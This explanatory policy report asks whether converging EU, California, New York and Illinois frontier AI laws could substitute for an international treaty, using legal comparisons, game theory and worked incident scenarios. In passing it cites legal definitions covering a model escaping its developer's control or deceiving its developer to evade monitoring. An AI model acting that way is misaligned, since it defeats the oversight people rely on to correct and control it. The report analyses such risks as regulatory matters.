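# Whether converging national frontier AI rules can stand in for an international treaty

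## What are the new frontier AI laws, and what is claimed for them?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted the first in 2024. California followed in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that reuse much of California's wording. The four sets of rules are similar, and the companies they cover sell their models around the world. One can therefore argue that the rules already work as worldwide limits and make an international treaty less necessary. The argument depends on a few technical terms and on what each law requires a company to do.

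### Models, computation and thresholds

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data and adaptable to many tasks. EU law calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model". Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3 among its examples as of March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these, and a statute that named particular models would go out of date within months.

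Legislators therefore identify frontier models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication, and counted as a total rather than per second. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in EU law and 10^26, ten times higher, in the US state laws. A processor performing a quadrillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach the higher threshold. Developers reach it by running many thousands of processors at once, which few companies can afford.

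Legislators care about capability and use computation as a proxy for it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in testing. California's legislature evidently valued this predictability, because the state's Department of Technology must consider, when it recommends changes to the definition, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can amend the figure.

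Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds of this kind "often imperfect but necessary". Governor Gavin Newsom had already described the imperfection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The level of the threshold also makes a large difference to how many models are covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Those counts rest on outside estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

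A developer that crosses the threshold must write a safety framework, a document that describes which severe risks it tests for, where it sets its limits and what it does when it reaches one. The US states require this only of developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The three state laws define the framework in identical words, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must take one of a few forms, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

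The framework includes risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must take further measures. For instance, a company might set one at the point where a model gives real help to a novice trying to produce a pathogen, and commit to withholding the model until certain safeguards work. Legislators fixed the amount of computation at which the duties begin, and US legislators also fixed the scale of harm that counts as catastrophic, but they left each developer to choose the capability at which it must act. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that companies pick their own methods and standards and must then keep to them. So if these laws have spread anything worldwide, it is mainly the obligation to have risk thresholds, and the levels can still differ from one company to the next.

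### The four laws

Commentators often refer to the first three lawmakers, the European Union, California and New York, as Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. Illinois (Springfield) joined later. Secondary accounts disagree about several dates, so the dates below come from the legal texts where possible.

The European Union adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages; the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties in broad terms, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the detail. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act.

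State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, after his earlier bill, SB 1047, was vetoed. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the enactment date given in AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). CSIS gives January 2027, but the statute sets that date for state agencies' first annual reports. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

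New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amending act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a text close to California's, effective 1 January 2027.

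Governor JB Pritzker signed the last of the four laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, but two of the main duties begin only on 1 January 2028. Developers must then publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other US jurisdiction requires. As of early October 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in operation, and the remaining duties begin in 2027 and 2028.

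### Duties, red lines and treaties

All four laws mostly require companies to manage risks. A company may build and sell a very dangerous model if it assesses the danger, takes the measures it has promised and tells the authorities what they are entitled to know. A red line, by contrast, prohibits a use or behaviour of AI outright, whatever safeguards are in place.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a prohibition than the final law does. It would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Hochul and the bill's sponsors removed that clause in negotiations. Even the clause was not quite a red line, since a developer could presumably have added safeguards until the risk became reasonable.

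Domestic law can contain red lines. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, prohibits practices that EU legislators consider especially harmful. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the list to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not market a system intended for that purpose. For a system with other purposes, the ban applies only if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not include a similar list of prohibited capabilities.

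The other distinction is whom the rules bind. A domestic law binds the people and companies subject to its jurisdiction, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds the states themselves under international law. RAISE applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". All three state laws also exclude the lawful activity of the US federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, although national governments are the parties a treaty would bind. The EU is a special case because treaties between its member states created it and its regulations apply in all of them. For countries outside the EU, the AI Act is still foreign domestic law.

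### The claim and who makes it

The strongest version of the claim is that these laws create a de facto global threshold, a limit that developers observe worldwide although no international law requires it. The reasoning is that only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and none of them wants to give up customers in Europe, California, New York or Illinois. Because a company trains a model once and sells it in many places, meeting the strictest common requirements everywhere would be cheaper than running a separate safety process for each market. On this view, governments would have reached a global threshold without years of diplomacy, and a treaty would largely write down what the companies already do.

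No single source makes that whole argument. The step about company behaviour comes most clearly from the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a George Washington University commentary dated 21 July. It predicts that many frontier developers will probably comply with "the strictest common standard wherever their customers are located", as global companies did with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The forecast rests on this analogy, and the commentary offers no evidence of what AI developers have done. It also asks only whether the three states have created a de facto *national* standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) answers yes to that narrower question, reasoning that developers will operate in those states and nationwide.

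CSIS describes "an emerging global baseline" of four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It found these in all nine documents it compared. But the nine include a vetoed bill, two bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, the voluntary Code of Practice, a set of company pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. The overlap is therefore better evidence of agreement about method than of a binding rule. CSIS also reports substantial disagreement over which models and which harms to cover, and it calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator".

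Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe an "overwhelming convergence" and a harmonisation of rules, but only between California and New York. They are responding to supporters of preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), who had argued that state laws would multiply into a patchwork. In a later Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices matter "around the world" because other governments face the same questions about testing and incident reports. They call California's SB 53 a critical first step, but say it should not be the last step in US governance of advanced AI.

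Politicians have made larger claims for their own laws, though these are still mostly domestic. When he signed SB 53, Newsom wrote of shaping policy "beyond our borders", and in the same sentence he gave the lack of a comprehensive federal framework as a reason. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes a statement on the signing of RAISE that called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker complained as he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation.

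In nearly all of these texts, state laws make up for the lack of a federal statute. Few authors say outright that a treaty is unnecessary. Their claims support a moderate conclusion, that the rules have become similar in method and large developers will probably apply them beyond the places that enacted them. Concluding that governments therefore need a treaty less requires two further premises. The first is that companies' worldwide practice would last without any commitment between states to sustain it. The second is that a treaty would have roughly the same job as these laws, which is to make companies manage risks and disclose how they do it.

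There are four objections to these two premises. The most basic is that similar laws create no obligation between governments. California could repeal SB 53 without breaking any promise to the EU. The second is that the laws do not cover the whole world. China is not among the four lawmakers, although DeepSeek and Alibaba, both based there, have models on Bommasani and colleagues' list of frontier models. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process that made the rules alike. The third is that each legislature can change its rules alone, as New York's did within about three months of Hochul's first signature, and Congress could override all three states at once. The fourth, a political objection, is that a government that does not want international prohibitions can cite its domestic law as proof that it has already acted, and this excuse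 becomes more convincing the more that law resembles everyone else's.

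## What does a treaty do that similar national laws do not?

A treaty can do six things that similar national laws do only partly or not at all. It can set a common limit, cover the countries whose conduct matters most, create obligations between governments, control how a government withdraws, allow verification across borders, and limit what governments themselves do with AI. Negotiators have to write most of these into the text, and they often leave some out.

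A treaty can set a common limit, meaning a figure or prohibition that the parties can change only together. The four frontier AI laws set no such limit, because each legislature can amend its own computation threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most would start regulating at lower levels, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would also prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. By CSIS's count, at least three models had passed that level by May 2026.

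Covering many countries is difficult with a treaty too, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Negotiators can offer states something in return for consent, such as access to markets or a share of the technology. A domestic law needs no foreign government's consent and applies to foreign companies that sell in the country. A Chinese developer must follow the EU's AI Act if it sells a model in the EU, but it can avoid the Act by staying out of that market. In both cases, the Act places no obligations on the Chinese government.

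Under a treaty, states owe each other a legal duty to keep the rules they agreed on. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, requires states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and bars them from using their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to (Article 27). The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. If the EU and the United States had agreed by treaty to require incident reports from developers, and Congress then abolished the requirement, the EU could claim a breach and, if the breach was serious, suspend its own obligations under the treaty. Without a treaty, the EU could only argue that Congress had made a mistake.

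Verification across borders lets a government or an international body check what happens in another country. Scholefield and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a party that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" of the other's facilities. A domestic regulator can demand documents from companies in its jurisdiction, but foreign governments see only what those companies or the regulator publish. Purely national checks are awkward for AI because the supply chain for its chips runs through many countries.

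Domestic law also rarely limits a government's own most dangerous activities. The US state laws do not cover lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act does not cover military or national-security uses. A treaty can cover both, and arms-control treaties exist mostly to limit such government activities.

Finally, a treaty usually requires a government to warn the other parties before it withdraws, whereas a legislature can repeal a statute without telling any foreign government.

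### Two governments that can restrain or race

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI development or race. The table gives illustrative scores for how well one government does, and the other faces the same scores. The two columns show the scores under different beliefs about what racing is worth.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
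| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other restrains | 4 | 3 |
| It restrains and the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. If the other shows restraint, racing scores 4 and restraint scores 3. If the other races, racing scores 1 and restraint scores 0. Racing is ahead by 1 in both cases, so its average score is 1 higher however likely the other is to show restraint. Both governments therefore race and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had shown restraint.

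Identical statutes would not solve this problem. If both legislatures required restraint, each could still gain 1 by relaxing its own law while the other kept its law in place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI restraint, assumes the same ranking of outcomes and concludes that without an agreement both governments advance.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason why governments might see the situation this way. It defines a government's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's:

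security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Because the weight ψ is greater than zero, a government that slows down to improve safety immediately becomes less secure if its rival continues. The danger that AI systems will pursue unintended aims is further off and carries less weight.

Verification can change the result if it comes with a conditional commitment, such as "we will hold back as long as you do". Suppose that inspectors catch a government that races secretly with probability d, and that the other government then starts racing in time to cancel the advantage. The cheating government scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3d. That is less than the 3 it would get from restraint whenever d is above one-third. So in this example inspectors could miss more than half of violations and still make cheating unattractive. But the other government must discover the violation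 and respond in time, because in *Agreements Have a Clock* no punishment is possible after a successful breakout.

According to the same study, the gain from cooperation limits how much harm from verification a government will accept. Here the gain is 3 − 1 = 2. If inspections do more harm than that, for instance by exposing military secrets, both governments would rather race.

But verification alone cannot start the cooperation. Inspections turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like the trust dilemma, where the main problem is each government's confidence that the other will cooperate. Even with good inspectors, a government that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

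In the trust dilemma, a government does best by matching the other's choice. If the other restrains, its payoff is 4 for restraint and 3 for racing. If the other races, its payoff is 0 for restraint and 2 for racing. Its choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other restraining. The expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for racing, so restraint is better when p is greater than two-thirds. A government that is 50% confident does better by racing (2.5 against 2), and one that is 80% confident does better by restraining (3.2 against 2.8).

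*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma because the race would be very dangerous even for the leader. Verification therefore "does not need to be perfect", since it only has to raise confidence above some level short of certainty. It might matter most at the beginning, and trust could then grow as each government watched the other comply. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), researchers first modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and some later researchers modelled it as a trust dilemma instead.

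The disagreement is about whether a government would rather win the race alone or have both sides show restraint. That depends on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is, and two governments may see the danger differently. The models show what follows from given preferences, but not which preferences real leaders have.

Similar national laws help more in the trust dilemma. A public statute with penalties is some evidence that a government means to restrain its developers, and it might raise a rival's confidence from 50% to 80%. The evidence is weaker if the statute exempts the government's own projects or the legislature could easily repeal it.

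Both versions also depend on restraint being costly, but complying with the current frontier AI laws costs little compared with training a model. A government may want such rules to protect its own citizens whatever other governments do, and those rules could last without a treaty. The case for a treaty gets stronger as the required restraint becomes more expensive, such as having to delay a model or stop training it.

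### Leaving a treaty and repealing a law

Under the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit clause, a state can generally withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56).

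Article 60 also lets a state respond to a serious breach by another party. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may end or suspend it. In a larger treaty, any party except the offender may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. Secretly training a prohibited AI system could plausibly meet that test. So the law of treaties already contains a version of the conditional commitment in the example.

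Changed circumstances are a much narrower way out. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, affect an essential basis of their consent, and radically transform what they still have to do (Article 62). A government cannot use this ground merely because a rule has become inconvenient. If it relies on this ground or on another party's breach, it must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally allow at least three months for objections (Article 65).

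A legislature can repeal a statute without having to give foreign governments notice or reasons. Domestically, though, repealing a statute can be harder than leaving a treaty. Congress has to vote to repeal a federal statute, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 on six months' notice and without a congressional vote.

Notice periods remove some of the benefit of surprise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a government scores 4 only if its rival keeps restraining itself. If the government announces its exit months ahead, the rival can prepare to race too, and both can expect to end up nearer 1. A government that intends to cheat will not announce anything, so exit rules are of limited use without verification.

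### Treaties can be weak too

A sceptic could reply that this compares real laws with an ideal treaty. Governments can refuse to join a treaty, withdraw from it or break it, and no world police force can stop them. Scholefield and colleagues, who favour a treaty, cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. It found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included ways to enforce them. An AI safety treaty would not be about trade or finance, and it might not include ways to enforce it.

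Russia's departure from the European convention against torture shows how little a notice period can achieve. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025 and left on 1 November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Росія вийшла з Конвенції Ради Європи проти катувань 1 листопада* (Новини.LIVE, 2026). The convention lets a committee visit places of detention. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the committee could not visit Russia to check reports of torture because the Russian authorities would not cooperate, even though Russia was still formally bound by the convention.

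The obvious test for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention's purpose is to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its gaps show what governments have been willing to accept so far, but a frontier treaty would not necessarily share them, because the convention was not designed for frontier models in particular.

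By late October 2026, twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had signed the convention, as had the EU, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May, so the convention was not in force. It takes effect just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three are from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

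eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the EU will join the convention but its member states will not, because the subject falls within the EU's exclusive competence. The three ratifications required from Council of Europe members must therefore come from the 19 that are outside the EU, of which 15 have signed. China has not signed and did not take part in the drafting. It could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

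Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic rules, whereas governments get credit for signing immediately. Governments may also be wary of the convention's Conference of the Parties, which would start interpreting their obligations once the convention was in force. The article reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but for now mostly sends a signal. Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify.

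Even in force, the convention would perform few of the six functions well. It sets no computation threshold and lists no prohibited uses. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments have therefore agreed to consider red lines separately, and they may set different ones or none.

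The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the lack of clarity about private companies, because they play such a large part in developing AI.

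Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national-security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption would probably exclude much of a frontier model's training before release. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the private-sector and national-security exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

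Enforcement is light as well. Each party reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years and periodically after that. No inspectors can enter another party's territory, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave at any time, with effect from the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the Council received notice on 15 October 2026, the withdrawal would take effect on 1 February 2027. Leaving would take about as long as New York took to replace the original text of its RAISE Act.

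The sceptic is right that a treaty can be weaker than a domestic law. The EU's AI Act demands far more of a frontier developer than this convention does. But the two can work together. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies by implementing the AI Act. Once the convention is in force, the EU will therefore owe other parties a duty that it currently meets through its own legislation. It could still amend the Act, but if it removed the protections without replacing them, other parties would have grounds to complain.

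The same arrangement might do less to keep California's SB 53 in place. A federal country may reserve the right to take on only those obligations that fit its division of powers. If the United States ratified with that reservation, the convention would bind the federal government and require it to recommend the relevant provisions to the states and encourage them to act, but California would not have to keep its law.

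### What a stronger treaty would add

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that comes much closer to covering the six functions. Developers could keep building above a computation threshold unless public auditors found the risk from a model unacceptable.

First, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set the computation threshold. The proposal doesn't give a figure for it. The institutes would revise the threshold as training became more efficient, because developers could then reach the same capability with less computation.

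A developer above the threshold would then face three kinds of audit. A safety institute or another public body would test the model at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the other two areas, information security and governance. The governance auditors would assess whether the company manages risk properly and whether its staff take safety seriously. If an institute decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused work on it.

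A public body, rather than the developer, would then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and it could do so before the model was finished.

Governments would check on each other by monitoring the supply of computing power. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation they used. Officials could trace chip shipments through customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite or from their electricity use, and conduct routine or challenge inspections. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible of these methods, and on-site inspections as much harder. They rank devices built into chips to report their location or activity last, and these need more research. The earlier example suggests that imperfect methods could still be enough if they give other governments time to respond.

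According to the proposal, the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it must include the United States and China to be effective. Similar laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois cannot provide either military coverage or the participation of both countries. These are also the hardest terms to negotiate, since governments excluded national defence even from the much milder Council of Europe convention.

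The proposal also has technical weaknesses. Tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. The UK's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, and small changes in the wording of test questions can considerably change a model's results. An institute could therefore miss a danger, or order an expensive pause on disputed evidence. Governments would also have to enforce any pause themselves, including against their own leading companies.

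Scholefield and colleagues also expect that institutes would need to accept one another's test results, because secrecy rules may limit each institute to examining models developed in its own country. The Chinese government might then have to trust a US institute's test results for a US company's model, and vice versa.

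## How alike are the rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois match almost word for word. The EU asks developers to take similar steps, but its rules cover more models and more kinds of harm.

### The four laws side by side

The table shows the laws as they will apply in 2028, once the last duties in Illinois have taken effect. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, though a developer that has not signed the Code can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

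| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue needed for full duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Power to designate other models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; large-scale manipulation; other risks to society and fundamental rights | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | As California | As California |
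| Harm that counts as systemic or catastrophic | Large effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, with no fixed figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | As California | As California |
| Safety framework | Yes | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publication | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | As California | As California |
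| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York |
| Outside audit | No compliance audit, but outside tests of models, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under a separate EU directive | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
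| Regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |

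The states used to differ more. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* compares California's law with the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computation, and it counted harm only if there were at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. It required no transparency reports, and it contained the ban on unreasonably risky models that Hochul and the sponsors later removed. The amended act follows California on all four points.

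New York still gives developers much less time to report an incident, and a repeated violation there can carry a penalty three times as large as in California. RAISE has no section on whistleblowers. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and California's Attorney General must report to the legislature on their disclosures without revealing who made them, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. New York's new office can also write its own rules and consider further reporting duties, so the state's requirements could move away from California's again without a new statute.

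Illinois combined New York's deadlines and penalties with California's whistleblower protection, and added a yearly audit. CSIS gives Illinois's typical reporting deadline as 15 days, but the act Governor Pritzker signed allows only 72 hours.

No state official can bring a smaller model under these laws, however dangerous it appears. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the legal definitions every year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

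### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

CSIS found four duties in all nine documents: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Eight also require security measures, such as protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Seven protect whistleblowers.

CSIS describes the rules as converging on how to govern a model and diverging on what to govern. The documents differ on which models and harms to cover, and also on which companies should have duties. For example, SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers, while California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters.

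The EU and the US states differ most over which kinds of harm their rules cover. Suppose someone uses a model to deceive millions of voters with personalised messages. Under the Code of Practice, the developer should have assessed the risk of large-scale manipulation before release. In California, New York and Illinois, the same campaign falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk because it causes no deaths or injuries and destroys no property.

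The four shared duties are also very general. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations also have to write safety plans, assess hazards and reduce them, so legislators working separately might have arrived at much the same list. Publication is more distinctive, but it is also the duty on which the EU and the states differ most. The states require a large developer to put its framework on its website and explain any redactions. The Code asks signatories only for a summary, and only as far as publishing one helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

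CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. But a developer that satisfies the Commission may still have to publish more in California, report sooner in New York and hire an auditor for Illinois. A company that wanted one worldwide policy would therefore have to combine the strictest parts of several laws.

### Three developers under the four laws

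The thresholds most affect companies that cross some but not all of them. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell their models in the EU and all three states in 2028.

Alder has annual revenue of $2 billion and trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the EU threshold and half the states' threshold. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so Alder must meet all the duties for such models. Alder can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission may reject the argument.

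Alder has no duties under the three states' laws. Its revenue makes no difference, because the states consider revenue only once a company has trained a frontier model. But Alder could lose this exemption without starting a new model, since the states also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Alder used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the same model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and Alder would have the full duties of a large developer.

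Birch has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has revenue of $300 million. The EU applies the same duties to it as to Alder, since the AI Act has no revenue test for those duties. In California and New York, Birch is a "frontier developer" but not a "large frontier developer".

CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million, but the statute also imposes duties on smaller ones. As Gluck explains, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic information such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights. They do not have to write a safety framework, set risk thresholds or publish risk assessments. New York and Illinois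 divide the duties in the same way, except that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

The frontier AI laws set no fine for Birch if it neglects these duties, though a prosecutor might be able to rely on some other law. In California's law, the New York State Senate's text of RAISE, and the Illinois bill as the state's Senate passed it, the civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers. According to LegiScan, the Illinois House did not amend the bill.

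Cedar has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has revenue of $2 billion, so the full duties apply to it everywhere. It must publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, and include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports. It must also send state authorities summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months in all three states. In California, these go to the Office of Emergency Services.

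New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's owners, offices and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, neither act makes approval depend on the model's safety. If Cedar failed to file in New York for a year, it would owe any fees due plus $365,000 in penalties, at $1,000 a day, which is less than 0.02% of its revenue.

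The larger fines also differ widely. The EU could fine Cedar up to $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. A first violation in New York could cost it $1 million, or 0.05%. For Birch, 3% would be only $9 million, so the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would apply.

### One incident and four deadlines

Suppose Cedar discovers at noon on 1 March 2028 that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt. Under the Code of Practice, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory has five days to report it.

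The three states require a report of stolen model weights, as a critical safety incident, only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. They require a report of one kind of event even if it injures nobody: a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

At noon on 3 March, Cedar learns that the thieves have used the model to disable a hospital's computers and that two patients have died. The theft has now resulted in deaths, so the states' deadlines begin.

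| What Cedar learns | EU, under the Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: intruders have copied the weights | 6 March | No report due | No report due | No report due |
| 3 March: two patients have died | 13 March | 18 March | 6 March | 6 March |
| 3 March: the attack still endangers patients | No separate deadline | 4 March | 4 March | 4 March |

If the attack has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU deadline is earlier and Cedar has two days, until 5 March. A developer that has not signed the Code must follow the AI Act itself, which requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

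The states also start counting at different moments. In California the 15 days run from discovery of the incident, and the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, 2025). In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the count. If Cedar had good grounds on 3 March to believe that the stolen model was involved but confirmed it only on 10 March, its New York and Illinois reports would still be due on 6 March. In California it could argue that it had until 25 March. The 24-hour warning must go to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, which need not be the office that handles AI incidents.

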